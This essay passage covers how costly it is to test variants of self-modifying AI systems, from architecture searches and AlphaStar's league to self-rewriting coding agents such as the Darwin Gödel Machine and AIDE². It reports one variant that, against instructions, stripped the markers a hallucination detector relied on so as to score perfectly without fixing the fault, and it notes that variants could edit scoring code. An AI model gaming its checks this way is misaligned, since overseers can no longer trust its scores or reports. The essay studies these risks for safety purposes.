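Language models take longer to train than small image classifiers, so full trials of many designs soon become too expensive. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a better version of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Training one small Transformer fully on the team's translation task took 300,000 steps, or ten hours on one of Google's specialised chips (a TPU). The team first tried to save time by using less data or stopping very early, but the results didn't predict well enough how a design would do on the full task.

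The search used a series of hurdles to decide how long each candidate trained. The first 5,000 candidates each trained for 60,000 steps, and their average score became the first hurdle. Any later candidate that beat it received another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more candidates, the average score of those that had trained longest became the second hurdle, and candidates that cleared both received a further 120,000 steps. Only the best 20 candidates in the search trained for the full 300,000 steps.

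More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed at the first hurdle. The search used 979 million training steps, and training every candidate for 240,000 steps would have used 3.6 billion, so the hurdles saved almost three quarters of the compute. The average candidate ran for about 65,000 steps, which took a little over two hours.

So and colleagues also tested whether a few long trials are better than many short ones. They gave several searches the same amount of compute but varied how long each candidate trained. They then fully trained the best design from each search and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original Transformer had a perplexity of 4.75.

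| Steps per candidate | Number of candidates | Perplexity of the best design |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 29,714 | 4.57 |
| 30,000 | 14,857 | 4.53 |
| 180,000 | 2,477 | 4.58 |
| 300,000 | 1,486 | 4.61 |
| Up to 180,000, with hurdles | 6,000 | 4.50 |

Full-length trials did worst, because they left enough compute for only 1,486 candidates. The figures are averages of three searches, and some of the gaps between the fixed lengths are within the noise, but the search with hurdles clearly beat the one with full-length trials. An agent that cares only about performance therefore has a reason to shorten its trials even if it has no rivals, since a shorter trial of one variant leaves more time to try others.

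A candidate that would have become strong late in training can fail at an early hurdle, as So and colleagues acknowledge. They accepted this drawback because dropping so many bad candidates improved the search overall. Very short trials could also fill the population with designs that were strong only early on, and the only way to detect this was to run some of them for longer.

Later searches reduced the cost further. *Primer* (2021) describes one that tried about 25,000 designs and used hurdles to cut compute to less than a sixth of what full evaluations would have needed. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the resulting model matched the original Transformer's quality and was 4.2 times faster, compared with about 1.3 times for the Evolved Transformer. The search in *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture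 Search* (2021) avoided training every candidate from scratch. It cost about $1,250 on eight GPUs, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer search, and the model it found did as well or slightly better in most of the paper's comparisons.

That last saving probably doesn't carry over to a self-trial. These methods estimate how good each design would be without fully training it separately. This is fine for choosing a design, but someone who wants to know whether a modified mind stays sane and loyal has to run that particular mind.

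Hurdles are more promising, since many bad modifications should fail quickly. In the *Primer* search, 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Shulman similarly expected most edits to an emulation to impair it. Small changes to a working design do better. When So and colleagues started their search from random designs instead of the Transformer, the best result had a perplexity of 5.23, worse than the Transformer itself. An agent that makes small edits to itself also starts from a working design, so fewer of its variants will fail immediately, and the rest will take longer to judge.

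### An estimate that was 88 times too high

The cost of the Evolved Transformer search was also disputed. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that the search would have emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide (284 tonnes) on ordinary hardware, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. They estimated that the computing would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million on GPUs, and noted that the search had improved the best translation score by only 0.1 points.

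Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. Most of the error came from their assumption that every candidate was a large Transformer, when the search had used a smaller one and fed it an eighth as much data at each step. This alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centre were also about five times as clean as the American average that Strubell and colleagues had assumed.

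Most of Patterson's team worked for Google, and the team included all three people who ran the search. They had records that outsiders lacked, but also a reason to want a low figure. Their count of 32,633 chip-hours isn't in doubt, because Strubell and colleagues had worked out almost the same number, 32,623. That number is in the same table as Strubell and colleagues' high estimate, in a separate row for Google's chips that gives a price of $44,000 to $147,000. At those prices, a candidate cost between $3 and $10.

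Anyone estimating the cost of a self-trial could make the same mistake by counting variants without considering how large each one was, how long it ran and on what hardware. Running all 15,000 candidates at full size, for 240,000 steps each, would have taken roughly 70 times the compute of the actual search. A digital mind may not be able to save compute by using smaller models or stopping trials early, because there may be no small version of it to experiment on, and early tests will miss faults that appear later.

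Whether the search was worth running depends on how often people use the design it found. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the whole search took 2.9 × 10^21 operations. Training one medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes about 10^19, so the search used as much computation as training some 280 of them. But Google then used the design in Meena, a chatbot whose training took 1.1 × 10^23 operations, and the search took less than 3% of that number. They estimate that the better design saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in Meena's training alone, fifteen times what the search had emitted. They object to news reports that counted the search as part of training every model, because researchers need to run it only once for each kind of problem.

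A digital agent can spread the computing used for a trial even more widely. If it plans to run a million working copies of itself, testing a thousand variants adds little to its total computing, as long as it doesn't change itself again soon.

### Variants that have to play one another

So far, each variant could be scored alone. That doesn't work when the value of a change depends on what others do, as in most competitive games.

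In StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its program for the game, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat its earlier versions as it learns to beat the current one.

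Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore trained a league. It had 12 learning agents, each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, or about 405,000 chip-hours in total. The league also included frozen copies of the agents from different points in training, and it grew to almost 900 players. Playing each of them against every other would take about 400,000 pairings, and one game per pairing is too few to show reliably which player is stronger. In the paper's smaller experiments, each rating took 11,000 full games, or 76 days of play at about ten minutes per game.

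To save effort during training, the three main agents mostly played against past players that often beat them, rather than ones they could already defeat. The other nine agents were "exploiters". Three played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, and six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. So three quarters of the chips ran agents meant to expose flaws.

In smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 points, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 84% of games. On the game's public servers, the program ranked in the top 0.5% of human players after 27 days of league training and in the top 0.15% after 44 days. But Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure whether an opponent could learn to exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz,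 a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

The league is the closest of these experiments to a safety test, since most of its compute went into looking for faults, though only ones that could lose a game. A self-modifying agent that will deal with other agents would need a similar search for its own faults. A change that makes it bargain harder might test well among its own forks, which all negotiate alike, but lead to ruinous conflicts with strangers. To find this out, the agent would have to test each variant against many kinds of opponent, including ones built to provoke it, which multiplies the number of trials.

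### How much a developer already spends on variants

These searches automated something that researchers routinely do by hand. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs from the development of a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, a project one of them had led. Over 172 days, the team ran 4,789 training jobs, which used about 240,000 GPU-hours. Training one model took 120 GPU-hours, so development used about 2,000 times as much compute as a single run. It cost between $103,000 and $350,000, compared with at most $175 for a single run.

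Final training runs account for a much larger share of the total at a leading AI company, but the share is still small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on basic research, generating artificial training data, experiments to see how methods perform at larger scale, and other work.

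The remaining 90% is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on trying variants, because it includes other work, such as generating data. The estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch AI based it on its own estimates of what the final runs cost and on news reports about OpenAI's spending. The figure could be off by a fair amount without changing the conclusion that a leading developer spends several times as much on research computing as on the models it releases.

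Spending has since grown. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, enough to pay for the Evolved Transformer search 60,000 times, even at the highest 2019 price. It also estimates that the final training run for GPT-5, released that year, used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. Epoch AI thinks a larger final run would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably decided against one because of strong market pressure. If so, OpenAI had the money for more computing but was unwilling to wait.

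At Carlsmith's central estimate, the worked example needed less computation than one large training run of 2024. A developer that spends up to nine times as much on other research as on final runs could fit in a self-trial of that size, but it would have to give up some of the experiments that keep it ahead of its competitors.

Epoch AI also points out that a competitor that learns what worked at a leading company can get the same results for a fraction of the cost. This weakens the incentive to run expensive trials of any kind, since a company that pays to test 1,000 variants may be showing its rivals which one to build. This is less of a problem for safety trials if the developer wants its rivals to avoid the same fault.

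### What the selection measures

Every method in this section selects for a measured score, such as points in a game, a classifier's accuracy or the quality of a translation. None of them checks whether the winning variant has also developed harmful behavior. This hardly matters for image classifiers and game-players, but the costs above cover only the search for a better variant, and testing its safety would add to them.

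Adding a safety score to the software would be easy. The system that Li and colleagues built can already judge each network on several measures, using the second only to break ties on the first, so a developer could put safety first. Measuring safety well enough at each comparison is hard. In their game experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues judged each network on its last ten games or attempts. Ten safe attempts in a row rule out only rates of misbehaviour above about 26%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 300 times as many attempts at every comparison.

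A safety score used for selection also becomes less trustworthy, because the population adapts to it. Jaderberg and colleagues guarded against this in their image experiment by selecting networks with one version of the image score and reporting the results with another. Selecting on the reported score could have produced networks that did well only on that score. A developer would likewise have to keep some safety tests out of the selection and use them only at the end.

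Selecting for performance first and then testing only the winner for safety takes the fewest agent-days, 3,000 instead of 300,000 in the worked example. But if the winner fails, the runner-up is likely to have the same fault, because after many rounds of copying most of the population will probably descend from a few early winners. The developer would then have to go back to a version from before the fault appeared, if it had kept one, and rerun the search from there.

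## Experiments with agents that rewrite and test themselves

Coding agents come closer to a parallel self-trial than the populations of neural networks do, because the agents write the changes themselves. A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions, tools and a procedure to follow. Because the scaffold is code, the agent can edit it. In these experiments the agents change only the scaffold, while the language model, which does most of the reasoning, stays fixed.

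### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Goedel Machines*, a proposal from 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite was worth making. Nobody can prove this for a typical change to an agent that runs on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

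1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely to, but every agent short of a perfect score has some chance.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
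4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best of the 80 variants solved 50.0%. The best openly available agent that people had designed around the same model solved about as many. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. A programmer might have made many of the same changes, such as adding a tool that replaces a few lines instead of rewriting the whole file.

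The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per variant. The system worked on two variants at a time, so each pair took about eight hours. More hardware would allow larger batches, but running all 80 at once would lose the benefit of building later variants on earlier ones.

To save money, Zhang and colleagues gave longer tests only to promising variants, much like the hurdles in the Evolved Transformer search. Every variant attempted ten tasks. Only about half could still edit code, and those attempted 50 more. A variant that solved over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked among the top two so far went on to 200. At the researchers' price of $350 for 60 tasks, testing all 80 variants on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000, more than four times the cost of the whole run.

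These tests are too short to show whether any single change helped. By the formula for comparing success rates, a 60-task test can reliably separate two agents only if their rates differ by at least about 26 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the difference must be at least about 14 points. The required differences are somewhat smaller when both agents attempt the same tasks. The total rise of 30 points is large enough to trust. The improvement also held up with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best variant 59.5%.

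The archive was very valuable. A version of the system that kept only the latest working agent reached only 23.0%, and one that always branched from the top scorer reached 39.7%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. These results suggest that a digital mind should at least keep its failed variants in storage, whereas Shulman and Sotala both expected it to delete them to free up hardware.

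A program that the agents cannot edit chooses the parents and keeps the scores. Zhang and colleagues left it fixed because evolving it would have taken far more computing. Keeping it fixed also prevents the agents from relaxing the rules for selection and scoring.

### Variants that beat the test

An agent can still raise its score by interfering with what the test measures. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from sometimes making up results for a tool it had never run, including reports that all tests had passed. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. Their detector checked the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool. The system ran for 150 rounds and scored each agent on three tasks.

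One variant got a perfect score after only two modifications. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the markers the detector looked for, without fixing the fault itself. The second-best variant had made real progress but scored only 1.67 out of 2, so a rule that adopts the top scorer would have picked the variant that cheated. The researchers caught the cheating when they looked at what the change did. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

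AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, hides more of the test. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to improve an agent that does machine-learning research. Each variant of the agent works on a set of research tasks and sees a score for every solution it tries. When the variant has finished, AIDE² grades the variant's chosen solutions on data that the variant never saw. It adopts the variant only if this hidden grade beats that of the best agent so far. The hidden grade takes little extra computing, because the variant has already produced the solutions.

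In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so a system with only that score could have adopted all of them.

The agents' speed-ups also became more reliable, which the grade did not measure. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gain survived when the code ran inside a real training program. The first agent produced a speed-up that mostly vanished, or code that crashed, in 21 of 38 cases (55%). The final agent did so in 12 (32%), and the engineers' agent in 15. Selecting for performance can therefore reduce cheating if the test penalises solutions that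 only look good. But there were only 38 cases, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which of the rewrites was responsible.

Hiding the grade from the variants does not stop a rewrite from winning by chance, and the system builds all later agents on the winner. AIDE² gave out nearly a hundred noisy grades, which made a lucky win more likely. The variants could also edit some of the scoring code. The final agent contains a patch to a scoring script that used to crash on every test case whenever one failed. The patch fixed a real bug, but a variant that can fix scoring code can probably also change it to inflate its own grade.

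Unlike in a self-trial, the rewrites in AIDE² came from a separate agent, the engineers' own. To test whether an improved agent would write better ones, Srikanth and colleagues gave the job to the variant from step 47 for three runs and to the engineers' agent for another three. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the variant and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. Three runs each are far too few to show which is better when the difference is this small, and the researchers considered a conclusive test too expensive.

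### Judging a variant by its descendants

A self-modifying agent will build later changes on top of the one it adopts now. It therefore needs to know whether a variant is a good starting point as well as whether it performs well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a variant's own score is a poor guide to this. They took the family trees that self-rewriting systems had produced and looked up the best score among each agent's descendants. The correlation between that and the agent's own score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine uses it, was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. An agent's own score thus accounted for only about 8% and 15% of the variation in how well its best descendant did. (The best score in a large family is also higher partly because there are more chances to be lucky, so these figures are rough.)

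The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its lineage. It adds up the passes and failures of the agent and all its descendants, then draws a random number between 0 and 1 from Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures). The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. For a lineage with 30 passes in 40 tests, the draws cluster around 0.74. For an agent with no tests, any number is equally likely, so new agents can still be chosen. As the budget runs out, the system narrows the distributions so that the strongest lineages are chosen more often. These pooled results had a correlation of 0.78 with the score of an agent's best descendant on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues removed the tests that would have made the comparison circular.

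The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates its tests one task at a time, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on a whole batch of tasks, even if the child fails the first nine. After each test, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either tests an existing agent again or creates a new one. It creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests this gives about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each, though the promising ones get many more.

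On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the tasks, and ran 800 tests each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. The difference in computing was much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. Since both systems ran the same number of tests, most of the saving probably came from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's better scheduling, which starts a new job as soon as any processor is free.

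Judging a variant by its descendants suits a search for performance better than a decision about one's own mind. An agent would have to let its forks modify themselves for several generations before it could judge the first change, which adds to the wall-clock delay. The theory behind the method also assumes that an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test happens or what happened before it. This assumption rules out late faults.

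Another way to reduce testing is to learn more from tests that have already run. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt and prompted it to improve. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) added two kinds of comparison that use stored records and require no new tests. The agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake. It can also compare its failed attempt with one at the same task by an agent from another lineage, and adapt whatever the other agent did better. When the system does test an agent, it favours tasks that some other agent has already failed.

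Liu and colleagues gave their Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 200 tests and 24 new variants each. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%, and both took about four days on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. On Polyglot, both started at 50.8%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score was only 74.6% without the comparisons between lineages and 79.7% without those between tasks. Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeat runs, so the exact margins are uncertain, but a 15-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot with no extra tests is impressive.

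The same approach could help with safety. If one variant misbehaves in some situation, the tester should put every other variant in that situation too, and keep the records to check later modifications for the same weakness. Liu and colleagues note that the method helps little until the archive contains some failures, and a rare fault may never appear there.

### Trials of five minutes

A tester can also make each trial shorter. In Autoresearch, a program that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each edited version trains a model for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit if the resulting model predicts text better. The agent is changing another model's training rather than itself, but the trial works the same way.

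The gains carried over to longer runs. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post about Karpathy's results, reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days on a 12-layer model and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept also cut the time needed to train a 24-layer model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* reports that a later round reduced this to 1.65 hours. Testing all 700 changes one after another in full two-hour runs would have taken about two months.

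The longer runs were a second test. The project's leaderboard documentation, on Mintlify, requires that an improvement work for models of different depths, so a change that helped only in the small model would not have counted. The five-minute trials predicted the results of the two-hour runs, but nobody has shown that they predict what happens over weeks or months.

Some changes win because the trial is short. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that found seven improvements on the same kind of task, with the same five-minute limit. Several of these improvements worked by fitting more training steps into that time. The last one removed a layer, which cut the model's parameters by 8% and allowed 14.4% more steps. With enough training time, the larger model might well have done better. The limit didn't always favour small models, though, since an earlier improvement nearly doubled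 the model's size.

Findings can also reverse when conditions change. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent that designed image classifiers, first for pictures in 10 categories and then, with a larger model, for pictures in 100. Blending pairs of training pictures lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the first phase and raised it by 0.77 in the second, and the effects of two other choices also reversed. The agent carried its old settings over without comment and tested them again only when a human told it to. The paper suggests recording the conditions under which each finding held and repeating the most important tests whenever those conditions change. A self-modifying agent should record its conditions and repeat those tests after each modification.

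For large models, repeating a trial at full size may be too expensive. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated attempt to improve the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters, about 240 times as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. One experiment took weeks on Nvidia H200 processors, compared with five minutes for autoresearch. Trying 700 ideas and discarding 680 isn't practical at that scale.

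### Predicting the result instead

If an agent could predict which edits would fail, it would not need to run them. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested this in October 2026 with a very simple prediction. Their agent's scaffold was a set of instructions and a loop that writes a program, tests it and retries once. The score for a proposed edit is a weighted sum of nine numbers: the success rate of the agent that proposed it, and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. (A standard program turns the text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a random projection reduces these to eight.)

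The weights have to come from real trials. Before each search, the researchers produced 96 edits, tested each four times on 16 tasks, and fitted the weights to the results. At each of the search's 24 steps, the agent proposed eight edits, and only the highest-scoring one ran. The parents were the four best agents found so far.

Darzi and colleagues compared this with their own version of Huxley-Gödel selection, which needs no calibration and can spend its whole budget on new variants. Every method got the same number of tests, 8,496 on HumanEval+ (a set of short Python problems) and 9,280 on Polyglot. A test here is one attempt at one task. On HumanEval+ the two methods spent their tests as follows:

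| Use of the tests | Linear score | Huxley-Gödel selection |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the 96 calibration edits | 6,144 | 0 |
| Measuring the agents that proposed them | 1,152 | 0 |
| Measuring the starting agent | 48 | 48 |
| Measuring new variants in the search | 1,152 (24 variants) | 8,448 (176 variants) |
| Total | 8,496 | 8,496 |

So the linear score used 86% of its budget for calibration and tried only 24 variants in the search itself, compared with 176. It still did at least as well. The next table gives the percentage of new tasks that each method's final agent solved, averaged over twelve runs. "Parent's rate only" is the same search without the eight numbers about the edit.

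| Model and tasks | Starting agent | Best calibration edit | Parent's rate only | Huxley-Gödel selection | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 24.2 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the linear score beat Huxley-Gödel selection by 1.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7, so the two methods may be equally good. The linear score beat the search without the eight numbers by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.0, so the text of an edit seems to carry some information about the edit's value. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks, the linear score and Huxley-Gödel selection were practically tied. Darzi and colleagues' version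 of Huxley-Gödel selection tested every new variant on the full set of 48 or 64 tasks, so it could not drop a bad variant after a few tasks, as the original can.

The predictions were weak. On calibration edits that Darzi and colleagues had held back from the fit, the rank correlation between the score and the measured result was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A weak prediction can still help when there are many edits to choose from. If the quality of edits follows a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations better than a typical one. An agent that picks by a score with correlation *r* gets about *r* times that, or 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations here. Picking by the score therefore gained about a fifth to a third of what perfect tests of all eight edits would have gained, without testing any of them.

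The experiment shows that predictions can replace some trials, but only those of variants that the agent was going to reject. The agent that each search returned had always been through a real test. The predictions also depended on more than 7,000 earlier calibration tests, so they moved most of the testing to the start of the search without removing it. In a search of 240 steps instead of 24, calibration would fall to 39% of the tests, provided that weights fitted to early edits still worked on much later ones.

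Running the tests earlier could matter in a race. The calibration edits hardly depend on one another, so with enough hardware nearly all of them can be tested at once. The search then needs 24 sequential steps, compared with 176 for Darzi and colleagues' version of Huxley-Gödel selection. Darzi and colleagues do not report running times, but an agent with plenty of hardware and little time might prefer the predictions for this reason alone.

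*Rehearse* (2026) found a larger benefit on the training code Karpathy's agent had worked on, with 30 minutes per trial. Its agent proposed several ideas, predicted which would do best, and ran only that one. After 30 trials it had improved the model by 8.9%, compared with 3.3% for an agent that ran the first idea it had. Much of the difference came from one change that the agent that made predictions found sooner. On two other tasks, the advantage took longer to appear.

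Predictions of this kind would be much less useful for finding rare faults. If each of the 96 calibration edits caused some harmful behaviour once in a thousand attempts, the behaviour would appear about six times in the 6,144 calibration tests, which is far too few to learn what the dangerous edits have in common. An agent could sensibly use predictions to decide which modifications to try, and then, before adopting one, test it as thoroughly as if it had made no prediction.

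### The price of testing one agent

Zhang and colleagues paid $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, or $5.83 per task. They paid $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks, or about 8 cents each. The price per task was seventy times lower because the Polyglot tasks were shorter and the language model was cheaper.

More recent tests are no cheaper. Srikanth and colleagues let each agent spend up to $5 per attempt on problems from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation problems from programming contests. With ten problems and ten attempts at each, testing one agent cost up to $500. On MLE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions, it cost up to $330. When they switched to the newer and more expensive models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, they raised the limit to $20 per attempt, which brought the maximum per agent to $2,000 on ALE-Bench and $1,320 on MLE-Bench. A single attempt could last up to 12 hours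 on ALE-Bench and 24 on MLE-Bench, and they extended the ALE-Bench limit to 36 hours for the newer models. Anyone who wants agents to finish such tasks has to wait at least as long as one attempt takes, however many machines they have.

A safety test that rules out misbehaviour in one task per thousand requires 3,000 tasks without misbehaviour. At the SWE-bench price, this would cost about $17,500 per variant, more than sixty times what Zhang and colleagues spent on an average variant. Testing all 80 variants would cost $1.4 million, while testing only the winner would have raised the cost of the run from $22,000 to about $40,000. Many developers could afford the latter. The tasks can run in parallel, so the delay need not be long unless the test is looking for faults that appear late.

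## What short trials miss

To catch late faults, testers have to run some variants for a long time, but running all of them that long takes a lot of compute. Testers usually start many variants, drop the weak ones early and run the rest for longer, as the Evolved Transformer search and the Darwin Gödel Machine both did. This works only if variants that look good early also do well later. Several kinds of experiment have compared early assessments with later ones, and the two often differ.

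### Successive halving

Successive halving is the simplest procedure of this kind. In each round, the tester drops the worst performers and gives the others more time. Suppose a tester starts with 64 variants, drops half of them at each round, and doubles the age to which the rest run:

| Round | Variants still running | They run until day | Variant-days added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
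| 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 1 | 64 | 32 |

The total is 256 variant-days. Running all 64 variants for 64 days would take 4,096, so halving uses 94% less compute. It takes just as long if there is hardware for every variant, because the last one still has to run for all 64 days. Only the seventh round could reveal a fault that appears after day 32, but a tester in a race would be tempted to skip it, since only one variant is left and the round can't change the winner.

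The procedure assumes that early rank predicts final rank well enough for the variant that would be best on day 64 to be in the better half at each of the six cuts. If that variant has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, and the cuts are independent, it has only a 53% chance of surviving all six.

Late faults are a worse problem. If the winner breaks down on day 60, no other variant has run for more than 32 days. If the tester saved the runner-up, that variant needs another 28 days to reach the same age, and it may break down too. The tester can guard against this by stopping the halving when four variants are left and running all four to day 64. That raises the total to 384 variant-days, still less than a tenth of the full trial, and adds no delay.

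### When learning curves cross

A learning curve shows how a system's performance changes with more training. If two curves cross, the system that was ahead at first ends up behind, and a tester who stopped before the crossing would pick the wrong one.

In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected learning curves for 28 classification methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves clearly broke the usual assumption that performance improves steadily and with diminishing returns, almost twice the share in earlier estimates. Some got worse with more data and never recovered, and others improved suddenly after a slow start. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for a simple kind of neural network and 58% for one kind of support vector machine. Crossing curves made successive halving less reliable. The 14% isn't an estimate of how often halving fails, though, because two regular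 curves can also cross if one method starts badly but improves for longer.

Yan and colleagues note that the usual formulas for predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning often do no better than picking whichever method is ahead at the last measurement. These experiments varied the amount of training data rather than the running time, and used mostly small, old-fashioned methods, so they are only a loose guide to how a mind would change over months.

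Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers for language models. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The ranking of two optimizers could reverse during training, because the learning rate falls towards the end and this helps some optimizers more than others. Wen and Hall therefore recommend comparing optimizers only when training is complete. Small trials also overstated the benefit of new optimizers. Other researchers had reported that these were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, but for models with 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast.

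A variant built for a long run can also look bad partway through it. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text) with checkpoints saved at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently did worse than the models whose training was planned to end there. A race decided at 20 billion tokens would therefore favour models designed to peak at 20 billion. The tester could instead give every variant a fresh run planned for the length of each round, which would take 448 variant-days in the example with 64 variants, about a ninth of the full trial. But a fresh 20-billion-token run may still be a poor guide to how the same design would do at 160 billion.

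A current score also doesn't measure how much a model can still learn. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a comparison of 23 checkpoints from a large training run, before and after a little further training on instructions. The two rankings were related, but the first did not fully show which checkpoints had the most potential. This resembles the finding behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

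### Short-horizon bias

Short-horizon bias is a systematic error in which the tester prefers variants that look best early over those that would be best in the long run. If the variants' performance curves crossed at random, a short trial would sometimes pick the wrong variant but favour no particular type, which might be harmless.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this in programs that choose a learning rate automatically. Such a program tries a rate over some number of training steps, then adjusts it to minimize the loss (the measure of error) at the end of those steps. Testing each rate over a whole training run takes too much computing, so the programs usually used only about 100 steps.

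The bias is easiest to see in a simple model where training is like walking down a valley with very steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point. Each step is partly random because it is based on only a small sample of the data. Big steps move quickly along the floor but keep bouncing up the sides. Small steps stop the bouncing, which lowers the loss at once, but they move very slowly along the floor.

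In the mathematical version, each direction has a curvature *h*, which is high across the valley and low along it, and a noise variance *σ*². If *m* is the average squared distance from the lowest point in one direction and *α* is the learning rate, then one step changes *m* as follows:

- new *m* = (1 − *αh*)² × *m* + *α*²*h*²*σ*²

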